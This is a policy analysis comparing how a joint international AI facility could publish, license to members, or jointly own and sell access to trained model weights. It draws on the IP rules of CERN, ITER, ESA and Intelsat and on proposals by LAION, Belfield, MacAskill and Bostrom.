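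CERN favours open-source licences for software, with exceptions. Its *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) recommends a proprietary licence where, for example, a commercial partner has expressed interest in a specialised application, or where versions made by non-experts could harm CERN.

CERN publishes its physics and licenses much of its technology. The distinction works because a measurement of the Higgs boson is easy to tell apart from the magnet that helped to produce it. A trained model is harder to classify because it is both a finding about what a certain method and dataset can produce and a tool that does useful work. Someone who wants to publish the weights can cite Article II, and someone who wants to license them to European firms can cite the IP policy, so founders who agree to "do what CERN does" will still have to decide which rule applies to the weights.

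### Who wants open publication for AI

openPetition hosted LAION's appeal from March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a publicly funded supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 AI chips, to train open-source models under the oversight of democratically elected institutions. LAION considered technologies like GPT-4 "too powerful and significant to be exclusively controlled by a select few". The petition collected 3,627 signatures.

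*Airbus for AI*, published by the Public AI Network, is more commercial. Tan and colleagues want middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan to merge their national efforts into a "Public AI Company" with a product to sell. A Taipei Times commentary in October 2025 restated the plan as an international laboratory that would train a family of open-source base models and make them "freely available as utility-grade infrastructure". A base model is the general model produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. In the original brief, national companies adapt the model, and each owns and runs its own version.

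Tan and colleagues favour openness but acknowledge its limits. They write that open source is "a mode of production, not a business model". They expect non-profit consortia to have little effect on the market, because such groups pursue many research agendas rather than one product. They would give away the foundation, and the company would earn money by serving models built on it.

Research organisations use vaguer words. In June 2025 CERN and three other European laboratories, EMBL (molecular biology), ESO (astronomy) and ILL (neutron research), answered a European Commission consultation on AI in science. In their response, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), they offer their experience as a basis for a "CERN for AI", cite their long culture of open science, and want research outcomes "broadly shared and disseminated", but they name no licence. They also hope that AI research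 will lead to "sovereign, competitive applications" for European industry, and a rule that gives the same model to industry everywhere would not obviously achieve that.

The *Public AI Policy Brief* from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, calls on the EU to support a family of open-source models "deployed under democratic control". A government can put its own deployment of these models under democratic control, but not what others do with copies they have downloaded.

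### The licences of public models

Several publicly funded models are already available on open terms. The best documented is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that helps distribute it, the team released the weights, the training data and the recipes, and fully documented how it built the model.

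Apertus uses the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep certain notices. This licence is more like CERN's 1994 licence than copyleft, because a company may build a closed product on Apertus and owe nothing in return. In July, CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, which has the same licence and can process images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

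CSCS also runs the model for its own users and, through them, for Swiss academics. People in other countries can download the same weights but need their own computers to run them. A joint facility could do the same, running the model for its members without restricting who can download it.

The European Union has funded similar work through Horizon Europe, its research programme. One project produced EuroLLM-22B, a model with 22 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a release date of December 2025. Its developers also published their multilingual web data and their training and evaluation code.

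OpenEuroLLM, the larger consortium that has promised full openness, has a budget of €37.4 million, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page by its partner ELLIS Institute Tübingen. In March, OpenEuroLLM (2026) was planning an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. The consortium argues that open models let countries and companies adapt AI to their own needs and keep control of it.

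Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports that the Commission's translation service released its EU Institutional LLM under Apache 2.0 but gives access only to legal entities based in the EU. Apache 2.0 normally allows anyone who receives a work to pass it on, so unless a separate agreement forbids this, an EU firm with access could lawfully post the model for anyone to download. The restriction would then limit only who can get the model directly from the Commission. In July 2026 the Commission also chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

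Governments are evidently willing to pay for models and give them away, at least at this scale. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a model that cost a hundred times more. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### What CERN and Mistral have agreed

The Large Physics Model that CERN and Mistral plan to build will be an early test of CERN's openness in AI. CERN announced their statement of intent on 15 October 2026. The model is meant to learn all the steps that turn detector signals into identified particles, which today require a series of specialised algorithms. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said the partners wanted AI capabilities that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared".

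In the announcement, the partners do not say who will own the weights, whether anyone outside the partnership may download them, or under what licence. The promise to share capabilities could be met by releasing open weights or by giving physicists hosted access. Mistral describes itself in the same announcement as a builder of open-weight models, which makes a public release plausible but does not commit anyone to it. Constantin reports that the partners have not given a budget or a timeline either.

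CERN's existing rules give some idea of what the final contract might contain. If CERN counts the model as a result of its scientific work, Article II points towards publication. If it treats the partnership as collaborative research with commercial potential, its IP policy suggests that each partner should own what it generates, and that they could jointly own what they make together. CERN would expect free use of the model for its own science, and free access to any existing Mistral technology it needed to use the model.

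That last right covers using the model and may not extend to Mistral's training methods. CERN may well want to retrain the model for its upgraded collider, which should start work around 2030 and produce ten times as many collisions. CERN would then depend on Mistral unless the contract provides otherwise.

### A rule made for physics

An obvious objection is that CERN could promise openness because its results have so little commercial or military value. The Convention also confines CERN to research on high-energy particles and closely related work, which excludes nuclear reactors. Seifert, in an informal history that he calls close to propaganda, suggests that American officials supported the laboratory partly because it would strengthen European science without spreading the means to build weapons, though his account of their motives is conjecture. The founders of an AI facility cannot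 separate out sensitive research as neatly, because the same model may help a chemist, a bank and a weapons designer.

For AI, the two promises in Article II also conflict. CERN acknowledges in its software policy that the owner of open-source software cannot control how others use it, and that it therefore cannot enforce its ban on military use. This is a minor problem for CERN, whose open-source programs include Indico, a tool for organising conferences. It would be more serious for AI, because a published frontier model would be available to every defence ministry in the world.

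The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). This is meant to bind everyone who uses the results, whereas CERN's clause restricts CERN's own work. A joint AI facility that published its models could keep a promise like CERN's but would have no practical way to enforce one like Dubna's.

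Advocates of publication see commercial value as the main reason to release models, not a reason to hold them back. LAION argues in its petition that small and medium-sized companies could adapt open models to their own needs while keeping full control of the weights and their data. More firms would share the gains, and fewer would depend on a handful of suppliers. This is a good argument if the founders want AI to be cheap and widely used, but it won't satisfy a founder that wants its own industry to get ahead, or a company that would have to contribute its secrets.

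On misuse, LAION argues that openness makes AI safer because many more researchers can look for problems and fix them. It opposed calls to slow AI research because, it said, development would continue out of public view. Outside researchers do find flaws, and a facility can fix them in its next release. But it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, and those who want to exploit a flaw have no reason to update.

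LAION does not want to publish everything. The petition proposes safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for work on dangerous microbes, where experts would carry out high-risk development. In a later open letter to the European Parliament, LAION also wanted the highest-risk systems tested in an isolated environment with robust security. Vincent and colleagues also accept that transparency can conflict with safety for some models, and suggest degrees of transparency. They describe public AI as an alternative to open source, so a government could offer a model to all its citizens without releasing the weights.

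A more modest defence of projects like Apertus is that one more model adds little danger if people can already download models that are at least as capable. That may be enough for a small national project, but the argument weakens the more a joint facility's models improve on those already available.

An ambitious facility would therefore need a rule for deciding which models to keep in the secure laboratory. LAION's test is "broad scientific consensus" that a system is dangerous. Scientists may take years to reach consensus, and the facility may have published the model by then.

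## License the results to the members

A joint facility could instead keep its models from the public and license them only to the states that funded it and, usually, to those states' firms. Governments already do this in other expensive fields. The members of ITER agreed on detailed licensing rules for fusion technology in 2006, and the European Space Agency (ESA) has rules that are more favorable to industry.

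### What members would get for their money

Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, doesn't depend on how many people use it. They project that the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they caution that the method behind these figures is unreliable. If a facility plans to publish its model, a government can refuse to pay its share of the training cost and download the model anyway. If enough governments do so, nobody trains the model. Under a member-only licence, a government that doesn't join can't use the model.

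Members would also be buying access to AI that they can't be sure of getting elsewhere. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), countries that depend on American or Chinese AI expose their economies and political systems to decisions made abroad. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports one such case. Abecassis and colleagues want members' firms to have guaranteed, cheap access to a jointly developed model, so the firms can spend their money on adapting it and building products.

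A benefit that a facility can withhold may also persuade states to accept rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together. States might first have to join an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if inspectors had certified its domestic AI regulation. A government that wanted the model would then have a reason to regulate its own companies. A facility that publishes its models can't use this incentive, because it can't keep them from a country that breaks the rules.

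The value of all this depends on how far the members' model is ahead of the best one that anyone can download. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were more than six months ahead of the best downloadable one, but only three months ahead in certain capabilities. If the facility's model were six months behind the leaders, its members might have paid billions for something close to what others got free. The threat of exclusion also applies mainly to future models, since a member that already holds the weights can keep running them. The facility therefore has to keep producing better models if it wants members to keep following the rules.

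### What the ITER members agreed

China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Article 10 commits them and the ITER Organization, the body that builds and runs the reactor, to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of what they generate. The Organization must publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, but may first take a reasonable time to protect them, for instance by applying for a patent.

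The detailed terms are in an annex on information and intellectual property, which applies equally to every member. A member that contributes more has more weight when the council votes, but it gets the same licence as the others.

Whoever generates something in the project generally owns it. The members supply much of the reactor as finished components, which their national agencies order from firms. If a firm invents something while making a component, the firm or its government may acquire all rights to the invention in every country. National law determines which of them holds the rights. The Organization owns what its staff generate, including staff seconded by members. When several members create something together and can't separate their parts, they own it jointly and have to negotiate how to use it.

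Owners must then license their results to the other members. For publicly sponsored fusion research, the licence is free and irrevocable, and each member can pass it on to laboratories in its own territory. For example, a government-funded team at an American university could use a Korean firm's invention without paying if the US government passed on its licence.

A member that wants to build a commercial fusion plant may have to pay for a licence. The owner must offer the member terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else, at home or abroad, and can't refuse a member that accepts them. The member can pass the licence on to its own firms. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages owners to make licensing deals. If the Korean invention also improved hospital scanners, the firm could refuse to license it for that use.

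Background IP stays with its owner. A member has to license its background IP only if it has built that IP into something it supplies to ITER and the project needs the IP, for example to operate or repair the part. If the IP is an ordinary patent, the other members get a free licence to use it for public fusion research.

The ITER members treated trade secrets more cautiously. The Organization gets a free licence to use a secret for building, running and repairing the reactor, but must keep it confidential and pay for any damage if it misuses the secret. The other members get no free licence, but the owner must make its best efforts to sell them either a licence or the same part. A company with a secret way of making superconducting wire could therefore keep selling the wire without revealing the method.

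The table sets out what an owner owes the other members.

| | Fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other commercial uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated by a member or its firm | Free licence, if the research is publicly sponsored | Licence on terms no worse than anyone else's | Owner decides |
| Generated by the ITER Organization | Free licence | Licence on terms no worse than anyone else's | Licence on terms no worse than anyone else's |
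| Background that is not secret | Free licence for public research, if the project needs it | Best efforts to offer a licence or the part | Owner decides |
| Secret background | Best efforts to sell a licence or the part | Best efforts to offer a licence or the part | Owner decides |

The clause on the Organization's own inventions refers to "commercial use", while the clause on members' inventions refers to "commercial fusion use". The difference may be unintentional, and it hardly matters for a reactor, but it would matter a great deal for AI.

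Licences to firms in non-member countries must follow rules that the council adopts unanimously, so any member can block them. The Organization keeps any royalties for its own budget. Firms encounter the annex's terms in their contracts. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that orders Europe's share of the reactor, has a model contract with an optional clause that makes the agency and the contractor joint owners of whatever the contractor generates.

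These rights are weaker in practice than they look. A member does not have to transfer technology if its own export control laws forbid it. If members disagree about a licence, they must consult each other and can ask for a mediator, but they go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

### How the European Space Agency treats contractors

ESA also lets contractors own what they develop, but it gives its member states less. Under ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014), the agency and participating states can use the technology for free in ESA's own programmes if ESA paid for all of the work. A participating state pays less than the market price to use the technology in its own public space programme, and the full market price for any other use.

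A contractor may refuse a request for a licence at the market price if granting it would harm the contractor's "legitimate commercial interests", which include its profits and its position against competitors. It must be able to demonstrate the harm objectively. Researchers in member states can use the results free for science, but the contractor may refuse them on the same ground. ITER has no such exception for commercial fusion, so an owner must license a member even if that member's firms are its rivals.

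States get still less when the contractor shares the cost. If ESA pays only part, in principle up to half, the agency can still use the results free for its own programmes, but the states' terms depend on how much the contractor contributed. Private partners have pledged most of the initial money for the EFAI laboratory, so if its founders copied ESA's rules, the participating governments would probably have to pay for much of what they used.

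In return, an ESA contractor that protects an invention but doesn't exploit it within an agreed time may have to license it below the market price to a firm that will. According to ESA's *Fully Funded Contracts (Part II A)*, a contractor may also owe the agency a fee for ten years if it exploits the results outside the participating states or outside the space sector. The fees can't total more than ESA spent on the research and development.

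ESA can also have another firm reproduce a product, but it must normally offer the work to the original contractor first. If another firm does the work, the original contractor must supply the necessary licences, documents and know-how, and ESA reimburses its expenses. For an AI facility, the nearest equivalent would be a right to have another company retrain a model. A company with a secret training method would find that right much harder to accept than ITER's terms for background secrets.

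A board of ESA's member states must authorise any transfer of ESA's own technology to a non-member country. For technology that a contractor owns, the board issues only a recommendation and informs the national export control authority. The board considers ESA's peaceful purpose, the competitiveness of European industry and what the other country offers in return.

### What the AI proposals offer

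Abecassis and colleagues, who cite ITER among their precedents, leave open the licensing terms of their proposed partnership of mid-sized powers. All members might share the licensing rights, or the rights might depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent each contributed. The founders would also decide whether to license the models, host them centrally, publish them or combine these options. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing only for illustration.

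CERN's members make proportional contributions, but a country that pays more does not get to read more papers. The system has nonetheless been presented as a model for scaling access to what a member pays. ESA is a better precedent for giving different users different terms, although its terms depend mainly on who wants to use a result and for what.

Scaled licences also require someone to compare the value of very different contributions. Leicht's *The Moonshot* lists what the democracies could bring to a joint effort. Canada and Britain have technical talent, Japan and South Korea have positions in the semiconductor supply chain, and Norway could host computers. It isn't obvious how many GPU hours a team of Canadian researchers is worth, or whether Norway should get a smaller licence because it supplied electricity and land. Equal licences avoid this calculation, although a large contributor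 may think them unfair.

Abecassis and colleagues insist that any agreement protect participants' existing IP and provide for sharing what they develop together. They say the agreement should also cover trade secrets, because frontier AI companies rely on them more than on patents.

Some AI companies are willing to share their patents. In 2026, ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group* described the Shared AI License Foundation, whose members will license AI patents collectively. A company gives up little secrecy by joining because patents are already public, so the foundation is poor evidence that rivals would share the methods they have chosen not to patent.

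Belfield proposes a different partnership, which would include the US government, its allies and leading Western companies, and would keep its computers in the United States. He describes two ways for the allies to use the finished model. In the first, the partnership runs the model centrally and users in every participating country use it over the internet. In the second, the partnership sends the weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which adapt the model and offer it to users there.

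Belfield compares the second route to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations in several countries. Inspectors have to check that the power stations don't divert the fuel, and they would similarly have to check that licensed companies don't copy the weights or train the model to do something dangerous. The comparison shows why inspection would be needed but understates how hard it would be. An inspector can weigh the fuel and notice that some is missing, but a company that secretly copies a model still has the original.

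The value of an ally's licence depends largely on whether the ally gets hosted access or holds the weights itself. With hosted access, the partnership can cut off a country that breaks the rules, but it can also cut off one that has fallen out with Washington. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and consult the allies. An ally that joined to avoid depending on American companies would then depend on an American-led project instead. Holding the weights would put it in a stronger position, but they could then leak from more places.

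Belfield's main precedent is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. Its partner countries belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they paid and affect how much technology they receive and when. Such tiers make sense for aircraft because a factory can deliver only so many a year. But a facility can copy a model for every member on the same day, so a lower tier would get a worse or later version only because the founders chose this.

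### Three states and one company

Suppose Canada, Germany and Japan set up a facility and copy the ITER annex, replacing "fusion" with "AI". A Canadian company takes part under a contract with the Canadian government. It brings a secret training method, as in the earlier example of background and foreground IP. The facility's staff, including some seconded from the company through the Canadian government, improve the method. They then train a model that helps a staff chemist find a promising drug.

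The facility's staff trained the model, so the facility owns whatever rights exist in the weights. Each state gets a free licence for AI research and can extend it to its universities. For commercial use, each state can demand terms as good as the facility gives anyone else. If the facility had promised the company free use of the model in return for its method, Japan could ask for the same terms for its own firms, and the facility would have to argue that the method counted as payment.

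If the German tax office used the model to draft letters, that would be neither AI research nor obviously commercial use. The ITER members could ignore such cases because offices like this have no use for fusion reactor parts. ESA's separate price for a state's own public requirements would fit better, if the founders extended it beyond space to all public services.

If the company instead trains the model on its own computers under its contract with Canada, the company or the Canadian government owns the weights and has to license them to the facility and the other two states. Ownership of the main product could therefore depend on whose staff ran the training, which the partners might have decided based on which data centre had room.

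The training method is secret background, so the company keeps it. If the company supplies training software with the method built in, the facility can use the method free of charge for its operations if it needs to. Germany and Japan don't have this right, but if they want to train the next model at home, the company has to make its best efforts to sell them either a licence or the software. It could probably meet this duty by selling them software that hides how the method works.

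The improvement belongs to the facility, which must license it free to all three states for research. But the company's method is still secret, and an engineer who studies the improvement might be able to work out the method. The company would want the contract to define what the secret covers before anyone started work, because later each side would have a reason to define it differently.

Assume that the chemist contributed enough to the drug to count as its inventor. Because she works for the facility, the facility owns the patent. The free licence covers only AI research, so it doesn't allow anyone to make the drug. But the clause on the facility's own inventions covers any commercial use, so each state can demand a non-exclusive licence to the drug and pass it on to its pharmaceutical firms. A firm may be reluctant to pay for clinical trials if two competitors can then sell the same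 drug. CERN can offer an exclusive licence in such cases, but a facility with ITER's rules couldn't offer one covering all the member states unless they gave up their rights.

If a Canadian firm had discovered the drug under its contract with the Canadian government, it would have to license the discovery only for commercial AI use, so it could keep the medicine to itself. If a Japanese firm had found the drug while using the model for its own business, the discovery would probably fall outside the project. The same molecule could be open to firms from three countries or exclusive to one firm, depending on who employed the person who asked the model for it.

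ESA's rules would treat the two contractors more consistently. The company would own the weights if it had trained the model under contract, and the Canadian firm would own the drug. Either could refuse to license a rival by showing that the licence would harm it, and the agency could step in if the drug firm patented the molecule but didn't use it. The company would probably prefer these terms, but Germany and Japan would have reason to prefer ITER's, because under ESA's they would be paying for a model that its owner could refuse to license to their industries.

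### Where ITER's rules don't fit weights

A patent licence gives permission to use an invention that anyone can already read about, but a licence for secret model weights is useless without the file or hosted access to the model. ITER's members have to notify each other of the IP they own and give details of it. A patent application would meet that requirement, but under a similar rule for AI, a government might send a ten-page description of a model and claim that it had met its duty. An AI agreement would therefore have to specify who receives the file and who pays for the computers to run it.

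ITER members can sublicense results only within their own territory, which makes sense for patents because each country grants its own. But a Japanese firm could run the facility's model on a server in Osaka and sell access to customers in Brazil. Its licence would be valid only for Japan, and lawyers could disagree about whether the model was being used in Japan or in Brazil. The founders would have to choose whether to limit where the model runs or who may use it.

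The duty to publish scientific results after a period for protection suits patents but not trade secrets, because publishing weights or an unpatented training method ends their secrecy, however long the delay. ESA's delay of up to 12 months, which gives a contractor time to file a patent, has the same limitation. An AI facility would need a separate rule for results it never intends to publish, and someone would have to decide which results those are.

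A more serious gap comes from how the ITER annex divides results into intellectual property and "information". A secret file counts as intellectual property if its owner has kept it confidential and shared it only with people who promised to do the same. Information covers the remaining results, including documented data and methods, and each member may reproduce it and distribute it to the public for non-commercial purposes. If model weights have no copyright and the facility has been careless about confidentiality, a member could argue that the weights are only information and post them online. The ITER members were presumably thinking of reports and measurements, but founders who copied their definitions could unintentionally give every member a right to publish the model.

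ITER's exception for export controls would also have a much greater effect for AI. Most of what fusion researchers share doesn't require an export licence, but a government may decide at short notice to require one for a powerful model, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the weights were in Canada and Canada restricted their export, Germany and Japan would have a free, irrevocable licence but no copy of the model to use. Keeping a copy in each country from the start would prevent this, but only for models the facility had already delivered.

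ITER's members also promised to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of their partnership, so its founders couldn't adopt that promise unchanged. They would have to decide whether a member's armed forces could use the model, and whether another member could block that use.

Finally, members will want to change the model. If a German hospital group trained it further on German medical records, the new version would contain both the facility's work and the hospitals'. The ITER annex defines improvements to include derivative works, but it has no rule that would require the hospitals to share one they had made outside the project. They could reasonably refuse, because the new weights might reveal something about their patients. But if every member kept its improvements to itself, the facility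 would have only the original model. The founders could require members to report what they had learned from adapting the model, but let them keep the adapted weights.

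## Own the results jointly and sell access to them

A joint facility could also keep its models on its own computers and charge for access. The states that funded it would own it much as shareholders own a company, and would earn money whenever firms in other countries used its models.

The main argument for this arrangement is that people will use advanced AI mostly for business. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Their preferred model for a joint project to build AGI is Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to build a satellite network and sell the use of it. People who plan such projects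 usually look to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, which does scientific research.

Selling access would ease some of the difficulties with publication and member-only licences. A government that refuses to contribute can still buy access, and its payments help fund the next model. Members buy as much use of the model as they want, so nobody has to decide how much each one deserves. Countries outside the project also have less reason to steal the weights or start a rival if they can rent the model and perhaps share in the profits.

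MacAskill and Hadshar claim that Intelsat is a promising model if states decide to build AGI together, but they don't argue that states should do so.

### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. Comsat, the private company Congress created for the purpose in 1962, raised $200 million in a share sale, and investors wanted more shares than it was selling. But the US government hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it feared the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent.

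*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains the founding texts. The members owned the satellites and their control equipment "in undivided shares", so each owned a percentage of the whole system rather than a satellite of its own. A member's percentage matched its share of the costs and determined its votes. Members paid to use the satellites, at rates meant to cover the running costs, repay the capital and give investors a return.

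The permanent treaty of 1971, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), made Intelsat itself the owner. It also tied each member's share to its use of the network, so a country that accounted for 10 per cent of the use normally had to provide 10 per cent of the investment. US officials had called this the fairest and most logical method in a 1967 proposal, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

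Because members owned Intelsat in proportion to their use of it, none could gain much by overcharging the others. If Intelsat had charged its members $100 million more than it needed, a member with 10 per cent of the use would have paid an extra $10 million and received about $10 million back as an owner. Under the operating agreement, which set out the financial rules, the board also had to keep the return on capital close to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk. Everyone who applied for the same type of service paid the same rate. Intelsat was therefore closer to a cooperative than to a company that tries to maximize profit.

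The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes. New members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, which kept the American share just above half. For 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the price of the service, the United States also needed allies with another 12.5 per cent. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, it needed allies with only 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

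### What Intelsat's contractors had to share

Intelsat owned its satellites, but usually not the inventions that went into them. Under the 1964 rules, a contractor had to disclose any invention or technical information that came directly from its work. Members and firms in their territory could then use it royalty-free, but only for equipment in Intelsat's satellite system. The rules exempted rockets, whose technology could also be used in nuclear missiles.

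The 1971 operating agreement let Intelsat acquire the rights that it and its members needed in common, "but no more than those rights". Contractors kept ownership of what they invented. Firms in member countries could use an invention free for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner. They could get background IP on similar terms if they needed it to use the new invention and the contractor was entitled to license it. The board could make exceptions, for instance if a contractor had already promised something different to another company.

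Intelsat's rules favoured members' industries more than ITER's do. ITER's members can refuse to share their inventions for uses outside fusion, but an Intelsat contractor whose amplifier also worked in a television studio had to offer it on fair terms to firms in every member country.

Copying these rules for AI would cause a problem that Intelsat never had. A company that owned an amplifier design could not use it to compete with Intelsat, because it had no satellites. But a company that trained a model under contract would own the product that the facility sells. The facility could sell access to the model without paying royalties, but its rights would not be exclusive, so the company could sell access too, perhaps at a lower price. A facility that depends on income from sales probably has to own its models.

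### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill turned the idea into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a treaty in plain English. The treaty would create an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries and very large companies could join later. Members would need the organisation's permission to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model.

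The treaty gives the organisation the intellectual property in its work, "including the resulting models". The organisation could later transfer these rights, with "the ability to commercialise", to one or more private companies, or release a model's weights. MacAskill classes both as major decisions, which require a two-thirds vote.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI for it, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise do. The ownership clause covers work done by the organisation, but it is not obvious how much of a contractor's work that includes. The models clearly belong to the organisation, but if OpenAI improved its own training method during the contract, both sides could claim the improvement. The draft also has no rule on background IP, meaning IP that a contractor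 already owned before the contract. ITER and Intelsat both needed such a rule, even though their contractors' main assets were not secret methods.

The draft does not give members a licence to take the weights to their own countries. Like non-members "in good standing", they could buy hosted access to whichever models the organisation chose to offer. A country is in good standing if it has neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. MacAskill says in his summary that access would be cheap, but the treaty text guarantees only the "ability to purchase" it. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

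Members would also get influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips, and a share of the profits "in proportion to their investment". The equity would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Not stated |
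| Later members, including companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Suppose the organisation makes a profit of $100 billion, and 190 countries with eight billion people in total are in good standing. A country of 20 million people would receive about $26 million from the part divided equally and $12.5 million from the part based on population, or about $2 per person. The United States would receive $52 billion, or about $150 per person, though it would also have paid for most of the project.

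MacAskill's draft ties votes to shares, as Intelsat did, but no longer ties shares to use. A country that held 1 per cent of the equity and made 4 per cent of the purchases would pay $4 of every $100 that the organisation overcharged and get $1 back. The United States might well gain from high prices if most of the customers were abroad. It could also set prices alone, because they are not on the draft's list of major decisions. Under Intelsat's interim rules, it needed its allies' votes to set the price.

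### What 52 per cent would control

The United States could settle every ordinary question with its 52 per cent of the votes. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the vote for major decisions, and the nine founders together have 67 per cent. If no other country had bought shares with votes, the United States would need the support of all eight other founders, and even a small one could probably block a major decision.

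But the result depends on how the organisation counts shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the organisation left those shares out of the total, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could then make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty. In his main text, MacAskill also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but his draft treaty leaves that condition out, so anyone who used the draft would need to add it.

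MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI existed, and half of them would be on its territory. As well as relying on votes, he would therefore encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

In a note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, suggests that the organisation could divide the key that unlocks the weights using a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. The organisation would choose a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key. Each of the nine founders would receive one other point on the curve. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find the key. Five founders together would learn nothing about the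 key, because a curve of this type can be drawn through their five points and any possible key.

This would stop the United States from unlocking a stored copy without five partners, though the computers that answer customers' questions would normally still need the weights in usable form. MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, but he concedes that the United States might not accept this. Alternatively, each founding country could own some of the GPUs and be able to destroy them if it thought the others had broken the agreement.

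MacAskill calls his support for an international project tentative. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

### Three other ways to share ownership

Other plans would share the gains from AI among countries without copying Intelsat. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that foreigners buy shares in AI companies. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to run a laboratory together. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium of states and companies, which would get most of its income from licences and services.

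| | Who owns the models | What participants get | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelsat for AGI | A new intergovernmental organisation | Profits and the right to buy access | States, by equity |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Dividends and a rising share price | Shareholders, under the host government's rules |
| Joint US-China lab | Not specified | A version of the model each, and about half the computing power to run it | The two countries together |
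| Global Public Benefit AI Lab | Not specified, but the lab would license its IP | Dividends for states and citizens, revenue shares for labs | Member states, democratically |

Bostrom regards his plan as an improved version of the current system, in which anyone with enough money can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. An AI company might issue some shares with one vote each and others with ten or a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, while the company could reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell.

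Bostrom thinks foreigners can rely on shares more than on a treaty. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, leaving foreign governments no remedy in American courts. As an example, Bostrom cites Roosevelt's agreement with Churchill that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop in the Manhattan Project.

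However, shares protect an investor's money but not its access to the product. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict foreign sales of the most capable AI. A French pension fund could then profit from a model that no French company was allowed to use. Those profits would be poor compensation for a government worried about dependence on American AI. Bostrom also concedes that the country where the company is based would collect most of the tax on its profits, which gives other countries a reason to prefer an organization like Intelsat.

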